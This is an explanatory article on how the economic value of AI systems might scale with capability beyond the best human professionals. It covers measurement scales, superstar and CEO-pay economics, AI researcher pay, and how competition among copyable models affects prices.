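# How economic value scales with AI capability above the level of the best human professionals

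## What capability, value and the curve between them mean

The value of an AI system's work depends on how capable the system is, but nobody has established exactly how. For a system no better than people, human wages are a rough guide, because an employer will pay at most a bookkeeper's wage for a program that does a bookkeeper's job equally well. The top human professional level is the performance of the best working practitioner in a field, rather than the median one. Wages are no longer a guide above that level, because no labour market sets a wage for work that no person can do. Economists, AI developers and forecasters have instead tried to reason about the curve linking capability to value. They disagree about whether value above the human range rises in proportion to capability, faster, more slowly or in steps.

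Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes treating intelligence the same way and asking of any job, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He expects the answer to differ from field to field, and rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

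### Capability has no natural unit

Capability is how well a system performs a stated kind of task. It has no standard unit, as length and weight do, so the choice of scale can change the curve's shape.

The Elo rating used in chess converts the results of games into points. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The zero is arbitrary, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. Odds do have a true zero and can be compared as multiples, but they measure only success against opponents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the measurement of AI, gives the example of a model that outscores another on coding problems at odds of 1000 to 1, which does not mean that it is a thousand times better at coding.

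A second option is to measure capability in standard deviations above the human average. On a bell curve, one person in a thousand is at least 3.1 standard deviations above the average, one in a million at least 4.8, and one in a billion at least 6.0. Each thousandfold increase in rarity adds fewer standard deviations than the one before, so even within the human range, which steps count as large depends on whether capability is measured by rank or by standard deviation. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares the two measures for systems beyond the human range and leans towards standard deviations. It gives a guess of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software.

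Output per hour is the scale closest to money. It has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one worker produces twice as much as another. But it is hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a set of AI forecasts, collects estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. A study by the testing organisation METR found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 found an average of 4.

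An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three programming systems enter contests and also work for pay.

| System | Contest rating (Elo) | Odds against system A | Output per hour | Value of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2800 | 1 | 5 units | $100 |
| B | 3200 | 10 | 10 units | $200 |
| C | 3600 | 100 | 20 units | $400 |

The same systems and payments produce differently shaped value curves depending on how capability is measured. The curve bends upward when value is plotted against the rating, because the first 400 points add $100 and the next 400 add $200. It flattens when value is plotted against the odds, because the step from 1 to 10 adds about $11 per unit of odds and the step from 10 to 100 adds only about $2 per unit. It is a straight line when value is plotted against output per hour, with each unit adding $20.

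Real measures of AI behave like this too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many standard tests into one scale, on which capability has risen linearly over time. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's time) that a model completes in half its attempts, has risen exponentially over the same years. Epoch AI, which publishes the combined scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, reports that five points on the index matched roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The two measures therefore show nearly the same trend on different scales.

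Neither axis is clearly the true one. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that if minutes are units of capability, this one upgrade was a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. But the upgrade was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 for the climb from one minute to 293. Epoch AI maintains that a ten-point gain on its index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay objects that the spacing comes from a mathematical curve the modellers chose for converting test scores into ability. That objection seems right. It leaves the ranking of models largely intact, but it undermines any inference from the bend of a line. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* makes the same complaint about slopes and turning points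 on any test whose scores lack natural units.

A claim that value grows "sharply" above the best humans is incomplete unless it specifies how capability is measured. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that around Einstein's level, relatively small changes in intelligence can produce large changes in accomplishment. It treats the step from a great physics professor to Einstein as one standard deviation in the make-up of brains, from 5.4 to 6.4. But that step makes such a brain about four hundred times rarer, so the claim would be much less surprising if capability were measured by rarity.

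### A yardstick for "above the best"

Forecasters still need some way to state how far above people a system stands. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the gaps between humans as its ruler. Its "superhuman AI researcher" can automate all coding and matches the top human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. Its "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence starts higher, with a lead over the best human that is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. With s for the number of standard deviations:

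s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)]

The system has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best human is one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the system has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it. On a bell curve, one person in 10^20 reaches that level. No population is that large, so AI Futures Project imagines drawing people without limit from parallel Earths.

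The bar also rises with the size of the profession, reaching 14.3 if the best human is one in a million. The definition of superintelligence therefore uses a standard comparison group. Its median professional is the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, if they had all trained for the job in question. This gives a usable definition of distance in skill, but it doesn't specify the economic value of that distance.

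### Better work, faster work and more copies

A system can be more useful than a person because its work is better, because it works faster, or because its owner can run many copies of it. Amodei describes powerful AI as having all three advantages, with a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields running at 10 to 100 times human speed in millions of copies. The total value of such a system is a poor guide to the value of better work alone. To estimate the value of better work, one has to hold speed and the number of copies fixed and ask how much a rise in quality adds. Redwood Research separates these factors by multiplying copies by speed to get the amount of parallel labour and recording quality separately as a position relative to humans.

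The separation gets harder on long jobs, because better thinking saves time. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? One can add up its ever shorter trips as an infinite series, but it is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, in which time the fly covers 15 miles. Someone who notices this finishes sooner without doing any single step faster.

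The savings from needing fewer steps and from finishing each step faster multiply. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as a colleague's, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long for the project. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent system would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The answer depends on how often human researchers miss shortcuts that their data already allow.

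Speed cannot always replace quality. An average physicist of 1915 might never have arrived at general relativity, no matter how many hours they worked on it.

### What counts as value

Suppose a thousand laboratories each gain $10,000 a year from a program that plans experiments, and its owner charges each of them $6,000. Revenue is $6 million, and social value, which is what everyone together gains, is $10 million before the cost of running the program. A competitor then releases an equally good program, and the price falls to $1,000, which covers costs. Revenue drops to $1 million, but capability and social value stay the same. The $5,000 cut from the price was scarcity rent, which existed only because one firm controlled the supply. Private value, meaning what the owner earns, can therefore change while social value stays the same or moves in the opposite direction.

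Output is another measure. For research, the natural measure of output is the rate of progress. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, measures progress per dollar of research spending, where progress can be in anything from the survival of heart patients to the productivity of a factory. Multiplying this rate by the money value of each unit of progress, such as the value of a year of healthy life, gives a financial return.

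These measures can give conflicting results for the same technology in the same year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts the roughly exponential growth in AI companies' revenue with effects on employment that remain hard to discern. The essay still calls money the least bad measure, because what a buyer will pay for an upgrade shows what the upgrade is worth, though not how much capability it adds. It also shows that capability and value can be only loosely related. Time horizons grew from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026, and over that period the effect on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a gain of at most about 20%.

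### Five shapes for the curve

Economists describe the steepness of such a curve by an elasticity. The elasticity of value is the percentage change in value for a one percent change in capability:

E = (% change in value) / (% change in capability)

| Shape | Elasticity of value | Effect of doubling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 throughout | Value doubles |
| Accelerating | Above 1 | Value more than doubles; at E = 2 it quadruples |
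| Diminishing | Between 0 and 1, without falling to 0 | Value rises by less than double; at E = 0.5, by 41% |
| Saturating | Falls towards 0 | Value rises less each time and approaches a ceiling |
| Stepped | Near 0 for long stretches, very high at thresholds | Usually almost nothing, occasionally a jump |

Diminishing and saturating curves are easy to confuse over a short range but diverge over a long one. With an elasticity fixed at 0.5, a millionfold rise in capability multiplies value by a thousand, whereas a curve with a ceiling at twice today's value can at most double it. A curve can also change shape, so value in a field might accelerate up to the level of the best human and saturate soon after.

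A percentage change needs a true zero, so this elasticity has no meaning on the Elo scale or on Epoch's index. On those scales, one can only state the percentage change in value per point. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that the annual revenue of the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, or about 17% per point. At Epoch AI's launch-time conversion rate, 15 points equal three doublings of the time horizon, an eightfold increase. A tenfold rise in revenue for an eightfold rise in time horizon gives an elasticity of about 1.1, so revenue has grown nearly in proportion to the time horizon. This figure is rough because the conversion rate may have drifted and because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

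### Complements, substitutes and the generalised mean

Whether value keeps rising with capability depends heavily on the other inputs to the work. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one easily makes up for less of the other, as with two brands of fuel, and complements if it does not, as with planes and pilots. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and inputs with an elasticity below one count as complements.

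A formula called the generalised mean covers the whole range. For two inputs a and b with equal weight, output is

M = [(a^θ + b^θ) / 2]^(1/θ)

where θ (theta) sets how replaceable the inputs are, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − θ). At θ = 1 the formula is the ordinary arithmetic average. As θ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the square root of a times b. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as θ falls without limit, output sinks to the smaller of the two inputs. Let a be the quality of an AI system's reasoning and b the supply of laboratory experiments, which stays at 1.

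| Reasoning (a) | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.050 | 1.049 | 1.048 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 | 1 |

As reasoning improves, the arithmetic and geometric means grow without bound, but the harmonic mean can at most double because experiments limit it. In terms of the five shapes, the arithmetic mean is nearly proportional at high capability, the geometric mean is diminishing with an elasticity of 0.5, and the harmonic mean saturates. Jones models the tasks of research as complements, with θ below zero.

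In the second row of the table, after a 10% improvement in reasoning, the first three columns differ by about a fifth of one percent, which no study of working scientists could detect, but they differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands after a millionfold improvement. Observations from within the human range can therefore fit several curves that give completely different values for systems far above it.

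The table also assumes a fixed supply of experiments, which is realistic for a month but less so for a decade. Amodei expects such limits to constrain AI at first, but expects AI to overcome many of them later, for instance by developing ways to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals. The curve for the same field could then level off when measured over one year but keep rising when measured over ten, so the question about being smarter has to include a timescale.

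## How small differences in quality earn large rewards

Leading actors, singers and chief executives earn many times as much as people who are nearly as good. *The Economics of Superstars*, a 1981 paper by the University of Chicago economist Sherwin Rosen, explained this pay without assuming large differences in ability. Small differences in quality can produce large differences in reward when one performer can serve a large market, which economists call the superstar effect. Because pay can differ much more than ability, high pay at the top of a profession is not enough to show that a machine slightly better than the best person would be worth far more.

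### Rosen's argument

Rosen's first premise is that buyers cannot make up for low quality with quantity. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) quotes him as saying that a "succession of mediocre singers does not add up to a single outstanding performance". By contrast, someone who picks 5% more fruit per hour can earn only about 5% more, because a farm can replace twenty fast pickers with twenty-one ordinary ones.

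The second premise is that one performer can serve many buyers at little extra cost. Before the phonograph, a town's best singer might be the best its people ever heard, but records carried Enrico Caruso's voice around the world. A plumber, by contrast, can repair only one sink at a time. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, uses US labour statistics to compare the spread of pay within both kinds of occupation. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. This fits the premise, although part of the difference may also arise because acting ability varies more than driving ability.

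Talent must also be scarce. An invented example shows how the premises work together. Two performers have qualities of 1.00 and 1.05. Each buyer wants one performance and values a unit of quality at $20, so the weaker performance is worth $20 and the better one $21. Suppose serving a buyer costs $2 and competition drives the weaker performer's price down to that cost. Buyers then gain $18 from the weaker performance, so the better performer can charge up to $3 before they switch. At that price, the better performer makes a profit of $1 per buyer, and the weaker one makes none.

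| Buyers one performer can reach | Total value at quality 1.00 | Total value at quality 1.05 | Better performer's premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $2,100 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 million | $21 million | $1 million |

The premium is ten thousand times larger in the bigger market, although the work is still only 5% better. The premium depends on how many buyers one performer can reach. If a million people wanted private recitals but each performer had time for only a hundred, the premium would still be $100.

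In this example, the performer's income rises much faster with quality than the total value of the performances does. A 5% rise in quality raises total value by 5%, an elasticity of one, because the example measures quality by what buyers would pay for it. The same rise takes the performer's income above cost from zero to a million dollars. The steep income curve reflects who gets the money and is a poor measure of how much better off everyone is.

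The premium is a scarcity rent. If a second performer of quality 1.05 arrived, or if someone could copy the talent, the premium would disappear and buyers would keep the extra dollar.

None of this requires a legal monopoly. Clement describes a model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which superstars appear under perfect competition. In the model, cheaper reproduction at first raises all performers' wages at the same rate. Further improvements in reproduction push out the least efficient performers, and eventually the best performer serves the whole market.

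### Why large firms pay more for slightly better managers

A chief executive's decisions affect everything a firm does. Economists study chief executives' pay with assignment models, which work out who gets which job and at what wage. Michael Sattinger developed such models in the 1970s. In his 1979 version, which Heckman (2023) describes in *Notes on "Differential Rents and the Distribution of Earnings"*, each firm hires exactly one worker, and output rises with both the worker's skill and the firm's capital. Autor (2026), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, stresses that a firm cannot combine several ordinary chief executives into one outstanding one. Under these conditions, earnings can be far more unequal than ability.

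*The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) applied the idea to chief executives. In the simplest form of the model, output is the manager's ability multiplied by the size of the firm, so the best manager is most useful at the largest firm. Suppose there are three managers and three firms, and the least able manager earns $1 million.

| Manager | Ability | Size of firm | Lowest pay that keeps the manager there |
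|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| B | 1.001 | $10 billion | $2 million |
| A | 1.002 | $100 billion | $12 million |

The smallest firm would gain $1 million by having B instead of C. B must therefore earn at least $1 million more than C, or the smallest firm would make B an offer. The middle firm would gain $10 million by having A instead of B, so A must earn at least $10 million more than B. The largest firm will pay this because A is worth $100 million more to it than B. A therefore earns at least twelve times as much as C for being 0.2% better.

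Bargaining could raise A's pay further in this example, up to $111 million. With many closely spaced firms and managers, the range shrinks to a single wage, and pay rises from one rank to the next by the size of the firm times the step in ability:

w′(i) = b(i) × a′(i)

where i is the rank counted from the bottom, w is pay, b is firm size and a is ability. Autor works through what happens if the best manager's ability drops to the level of the worst. Every firm except the smallest then has to make do with a slightly less able manager, and the total loss of output exactly equals the fall in that one manager's pay. The high wage therefore pays for a real gain, even though the difference in ability is tiny.

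Autor also notes that the model's ability scale is arbitrary. If the scale is stretched and the formula for output is given an offsetting change, everyone's pay stays the same. As with Elo ratings, data on pay and firm size can therefore show what a step in ability is worth at a given firm, but not how large the step is.

### How much better is the best chief executive?

Terviö found that most of the variation in chief executives' pay came from differences between firms, and that the implied differences in ability were small. In the slides *Difference That CEOs Make*, Terviö (2007) valued the scarce ability of the chief executives of the 1,000 largest US firms at $21–25 billion in 2004, an average of $21–25 million per firm.

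Also in 2008, Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, derived a formula for pay:

w = D × S*^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)

Here S is the market value of the executive's own firm, S* is the value of a reference firm (the 250th largest), and D is a constant. The exponents depend on how quickly firm size falls with rank (α), how talent is spaced at the top (β) and how the effect of talent grows with firm size (γ). US data suggest values of about 1, 2/3 and 1, which gives

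w = D × S*^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

A firm eight times as large as another therefore pays its chief executive twice as much in the same year. If all firms grow eightfold, pay grows eightfold too, because every firm bids more for the same people. The fitted value of β implies that talent has an upper limit, but pay in the model rises without limit as firms grow.

Using figures for 2004, Gabaix and Landier then estimated that the 250th-largest firm's value would rise by 0.016% if it could replace its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at no extra salary. For a firm worth $25 billion, that is about $4 million. Yet the best chief executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th.

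A simpler but rougher argument is that if a firm worth $25 billion won't pay an extra $25 million for a better chief executive, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to its value.

Both arguments infer ability from what boards pay, so they are not independent evidence that the differences are small. Boards judge candidates on noisy records, and Gabaix and Landier accept that true talent surely varies more than the market's estimate of it.

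The formula has a mixed record. It fits the period from 1980 to 2003, when the pay of US chief executives and the value of large firms both rose about sixfold. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later checked it against the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, firm value fell by 17% and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay rose by 22%. But US executive pay barely changed between 1936 and 1970, which the simple model cannot explain, and executive pay in Japan did not keep up with the surge in firm values there during the 1980s.

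Pay can also rise without any change in talent or firm size. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if a tenth of firms decide to pay twice as much as similar firms, the pay of all chief executives roughly doubles, because the other firms have to compete. A large rise in pay is therefore not reliable evidence that executives have become much better.

### A test from the arrival of television

Television made it possible to test Rosen's theory without measuring talent. Before television, a successful US entertainer typically performed for a few hundred people at a time. Early stations greatly enlarged the audience, but they had to film near their antennas, so each new station created opportunities for local performers. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used 1940 to 1970 census data on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers to compare 722 local labour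 markets as stations opened at different times.

A new television station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers who were in the top 1% of US earners, from about 4% to 8%. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of US pay rose by about half, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles became rarer, and low-paid jobs became more common. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal.

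Koenig could check whether stations had opened in places where top incomes were already about to rise, because in 1948 the US regulator discovered an error in its model of signal interference and froze new licences for four years. Places that had been next in line for a station showed no similar rise in top entertainers' pay. In places that did get stations, television did not affect the top incomes of doctors, engineers and managers. After videotape arrived in 1956, filming no longer had to be local, and by 1970 the local effect had disappeared.

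The performers had not suddenly become more talented. About 60% of the later television stars whom Koenig traced in the 1940 census were in the top tenth of earners before television existed. Migration could explain at most a quarter of the effect. This is strong evidence that greater reach alone can change who earns what, although it does not show how much better the stars were than their rivals.

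Pay rose less than in the invented example, where the premium grew in proportion to the market. Koenig's estimates, reproduced by Autor, imply that doubling the audience raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by only about 11 or 12%. This may be partly because many of these entertainers were not on the air, and station owners probably kept some of the gain.

### Scarcity without rare ability

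Rewards can also change because employers get better at finding talent. Autor illustrates this with a simplified film industry, based on another model by Terviö. Making a film costs $4 million, and its quality equals the star's talent, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Nobody knows a newcomer's talent until their first film comes out, and then everybody does. A career lasts up to 16 films.

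If newcomers cannot pay for a chance to perform, studios need $80,000 per unit of quality to break even, since the average newcomer has a talent of 50. Everyone with a talent above 50 stays in the business. These established stars have an average talent of 75 and earn an average of $30 million each over the rest of their careers.

Now suppose that newcomers can pay $1.5 million to appear in their first film. Studios try out more of them and keep only those whose talent is above 80. The price per unit of quality falls to $50,000. The average talent of established stars rises to 90, but their average career earnings fall to $7.5 million. The distribution of talent among newcomers is the same in both cases. Autor concludes that finding talent is costly, but that talent itself is not fundamentally scarce. If so, much of a star's pay is a rent for being one of the few whose ability is already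 known.

### Markets and contests

In Rosen's market, the better performer's premium matches the extra value buyers receive, since each gets a performance worth a dollar more. In a contest for a fixed prize, however, the loser loses whatever the winner gains.

At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. One way to tell a contest like this from a market is to imagine everyone improving equally. If both performers in the earlier example became 5% better, every buyer would get more for their money, but spectators would gain little from every sprinter running 5% faster, and the same people would win the medals.

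Contests can therefore reward spending that benefits hardly anyone. Suppose two trading firms compete for $10 million a year in profits that go to whoever trades first. They are equally fast, so each expects $5 million. A faster connection costs $4 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every time and keeps $6 million, while its rival gets nothing. Both firms therefore buy it, are equally fast again and keep only $1 million each. Together they spend $8 million a year to divide the same profits as before. Epoch AI uses high-frequency trading as an example of such spending, although it gives no figures for the costs or benefits.

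In a contest, the private value of a competitor's capability depends on the rival's level. It jumps when the competitor overtakes the rival, even if social value barely changes. Many real rewards depend on both rank and value to others, since a faster sprinter may also draw a larger crowd.

### The pay of AI researchers

AI research has features of both a market and a contest. Epoch AI roughly estimates, partly from news reports, that postdoctoral researchers earn around $50,000 a year and superstar researchers at leading AI companies earn more than $30 million. Epoch AI argues that large pay gaps would appear even if the best researchers were only slightly better than others, though many people explain the gap by saying they are ten or a hundred times better.

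The AI market is large enough for small improvements in quality to be worth a lot. ChatGPT had almost a billion users in May 2026, and a few models served all of them. A researcher who makes a model worth ten cents more a year to each of a billion users adds $100 million in value a year.

The other condition is that a company cannot replace one excellent researcher with several good ones. Epoch AI attributes this to limited computing power, which restricts how many experiments a company can run. Suppose it can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar, who has better research taste, gets useful insights from three of them, while a very good researcher gets them from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

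The example assumes that the very good researchers all find the same things. If their ideas differed, a second researcher would add insights that the first had missed, and having more researchers would partly make up for lower quality. The assumed difference in quality is 50% (three insights rather than two), which is not tiny but is far smaller than the differences in pay.

More computing power could also substitute for taste. If the very good researcher's success rate held steady, fifteen experiments would yield the same three insights that the superstar gets from ten. Avoiding those five extra experiments saves the company $100 million if each costs $20 million, but the same skill saves only $5 million if each costs $1 million. Computing power plays the same role here as firm size does in the pay of chief executives.

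Epoch AI suggests that AI companies may be racing to automate much of human labour, a prize potentially worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. For a prize of $10 trillion, raising a company's chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100 million. Meta reportedly offered pay packages of that size to attract researchers from OpenAI. But when a hire raises one company's chance at its rivals' expense, society gains only if the hire also makes the technology better, safer or available sooner. Epoch AI accepts that the race could push spending on researchers beyond what is socially worthwhile, but nobody has measured how much of their pay is due to the race.

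Top researchers are also paid for knowing the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many for managing teams. A few generous offers may force every company to pay more, as in Gabaix and Landier's calculation.

### Working back from pay to quality

In a competitive market, a pay gap is roughly the difference in quality multiplied by the stakes, so the gap alone is not enough to infer the difference in quality. An employer that pays one researcher $29 million more than another might expect a 2.9% improvement in a project worth $1 billion or a 0.029% improvement in one worth $100 billion.

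Pay shows who employers think is better and the least they expect to gain from that person. The actual gain can be much larger. Gabaix and Landier describe an early version of Terviö's work in which the scarce ability of the top 1,000 chief executives in 1999 was worth $25–37 billion, while their total pay was about $5 billion.

None of this proves that the best researchers are only slightly better than their colleagues, since large differences in quality would also produce large differences in pay. Epoch AI notes that if research requires several skills whose effects multiply, output itself could be very unequal.

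Whether pay gaps reflect differences in quality or high stakes matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. If a hundredfold pay gap reflects a hundredfold gap in research quality, a system that matches a top researcher would speed up progress far more than one that matches an average researcher. If most of the gap arises because high stakes make small differences in quality valuable, the advantage is much smaller. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring researchers' output rather than their pay.

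## What happens to the reward when the best can be copied

Rosen's superstars earn so much partly because nobody can copy their talent. An AI developer can run as many copies of its best model as its computer chips can support. It can still collect the reward because it owns all the copies, much as a record company owns a recording. The reward shrinks when other developers train models that are just as good, because competition then pushes the price towards the cost of computation, however capable the models are.

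### What a lead is worth

Suppose several companies sell AI systems that review contracts, and each review uses $1 of computation. A review by the leader's system is worth $10 to a buyer, and a review by any rival's system is worth $9. Competition keeps the rivals' price at $1, and the leader's price has the same limit as the better performer's in Rosen's market:

highest price = rivals' price + (worth of leader's work − worth of rivals' work)

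| Situation | Worth of leader's review | Worth of a rival's review | Leader's highest price | Leader's profit | Total gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | $10 | $9 | $2 | $1 | $9 |
| Everyone improves by $90 | $100 | $99 | $2 | $1 | $99 |
| Only the leader improves | $100 | $9 | $92 | $91 | $99 |
| Rivals draw level | $100 | $100 | $1 | $0 | $99 |

The social value of a review is the total gain from it, which depends on how good the best system is, while the leader's profit is private value and depends on its lead over the next-best system. If every system improves by $90 a review, social value rises elevenfold but the leader earns no more than before. If the leader alone improves and its rivals later catch up, the leader loses $91 a review and buyers gain the same amount.

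The leader's profit depends on how many dollars more its work is worth than a rival's. If the leader's review were worth $10 and the rival's $9, the leader's profit would be $1. If both reviews became ten times as valuable, the rival's would still be worth 90% of the leader's, but the leader's profit would rise to $10. Private value can therefore grow with capability even when competitors keep pace, provided the dollar gap widens.

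A price of $1 covers running the system but not training it. A developer that spent $1 billion on training and earns $1 per review after running costs has to sell a billion reviews before its rivals catch up to recover the training cost. If chips are scarce, competition cannot push the price all the way down, and some of the scarcity rent goes to the chips' owners.

### Where to send a genius

Being able to copy the best minds also changes which problems they should work on. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) compares two kinds of worker. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, like a paralegal applying precedent. Geniuses create new knowledge to answer each question, which takes more effort the further the question is from what is already known.

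Agrawal and colleagues place questions evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. True answers drift at random along the line, so a guess based on the known answer becomes less reliable with distance. If d is the distance from the known answer, the value of each worker's answer is

routine: 1 − d/q up to a distance of q, and 0 beyond it

genius: 1 − ηd²

where q is the distance at which guesses become too unreliable to act on, and η (eta) sets how quickly a genius's costs rise. AI geniuses follow the same formula as human ones, with an η that is equal or higher. The table uses invented values: q is 0.25, and η is 2 for humans and 3 for AI.

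| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Human genius's lead over routine worker | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

While geniuses are scarce, a manager should send them where they add most compared with a routine worker. In the table that is at a distance of 0.25, exactly where routine workers have to give up. The hardest questions are a worse use of a genius's time and go unanswered. (For some values of q and η the best place is slightly inside the boundary.)

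An unlimited supply of AI geniuses changes this in two stages. At first, firms leave routine workers on their old questions. AI geniuses take over the easier part of the human geniuses' work and start on questions that nobody answered before, while the human geniuses move to the most distant ones, where their lead over AI is largest. Later, managers also reassign the routine work, and routine workers lose all of it if η for AI is at most 1/q² (16 in this example). Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the evidence on jobs so far mixed, although early-career employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

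In the example, the average value of an answer triples, from 0.25 with routine workers alone to 0.75 with AI geniuses. But the most a human genius can add to a question falls from 0.88 to 0.25, and would fall to zero if AI were equally efficient. As in the contract example, social value rises while the scarcity rent shrinks.

The theory is less useful for systems that surpass the best people, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI geniuses are never better than human ones. If we extend the formula to such systems, the average value of an AI answer is 1 − η/12. Cutting η from 3 to 1 raises that average from 0.75 to 0.92, and even at η = 0, the best possible case, it only reaches 1. The value levels off only because the set of questions is fixed and no answer can be worth more than 1.

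The result that AI geniuses displace routine workers also depends on ignoring hiring costs. A genius adds almost nothing on questions close to the known answer. If hiring an AI genius cost 0.4 more per question than hiring a routine worker, a manager would keep routine workers on all questions within about 0.11 of the known answer, which make up 22% of the total. The routine worker could also be a cheaper AI model.

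### Too many proposals to test

An answer has no value until somebody uses it. In a separate essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises, Agrawal and Gans expect much of the new problem-solving capacity to sit idle at first, because contracts, workflows and equipment change slowly and firms cannot test proposals fast enough. A proposal that looks persuasive can fail in production because of poor data or human factors, so firms need pilots, audits and controlled comparisons. Agrawal and Gans expect private firms to invest too little in such experiments, and regulators to learn too slowly.

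Suppose a laboratory can test ten proposals a month, and one in ten works, but nobody can tell which ones will work without testing them. The laboratory averages one success a month whether its copies of an AI genius write ten proposals or ten thousand. A better AI whose proposals work one time in five would raise the average to two. When testing limits output, extra copies therefore lose their value sooner than extra quality does.

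Agrawal and Gans expect the supply of questions to grow in the longer run, as firms start to use genius on problems once too small or too difficult to be worth the expense. In the formula, this lengthens the line and raises the ceiling on total value.

### Prices when rivals catch up

The market for AI models allows a partial test of these ideas. Developers charge businesses by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. The late 2026 prices below come from a programmer's running record (Willison, 2026) and Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*.

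| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |

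The most expensive models cost 80 times as much per token as the cheapest. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their best models, and both recently cut that price by 20%. Small models got cheaper much faster. In July 2026, Anthropic's cheapest model cost ten times as much as Haiku 5.5 does now.

Competition probably caused some of these cuts. In July, OpenAI cut the price of an earlier version of Luna by 80%. It credited efficiency gains, including engineering work that lowered its serving costs by 20%. Unless it made much larger savings elsewhere, the old price was well above the cost of computation. The same month, Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its flat-rate subscriptions. It had said the removal was due to a shortage of computing capacity. Willison thinks Anthropic changed its mind mainly because OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered a model of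 the same class.

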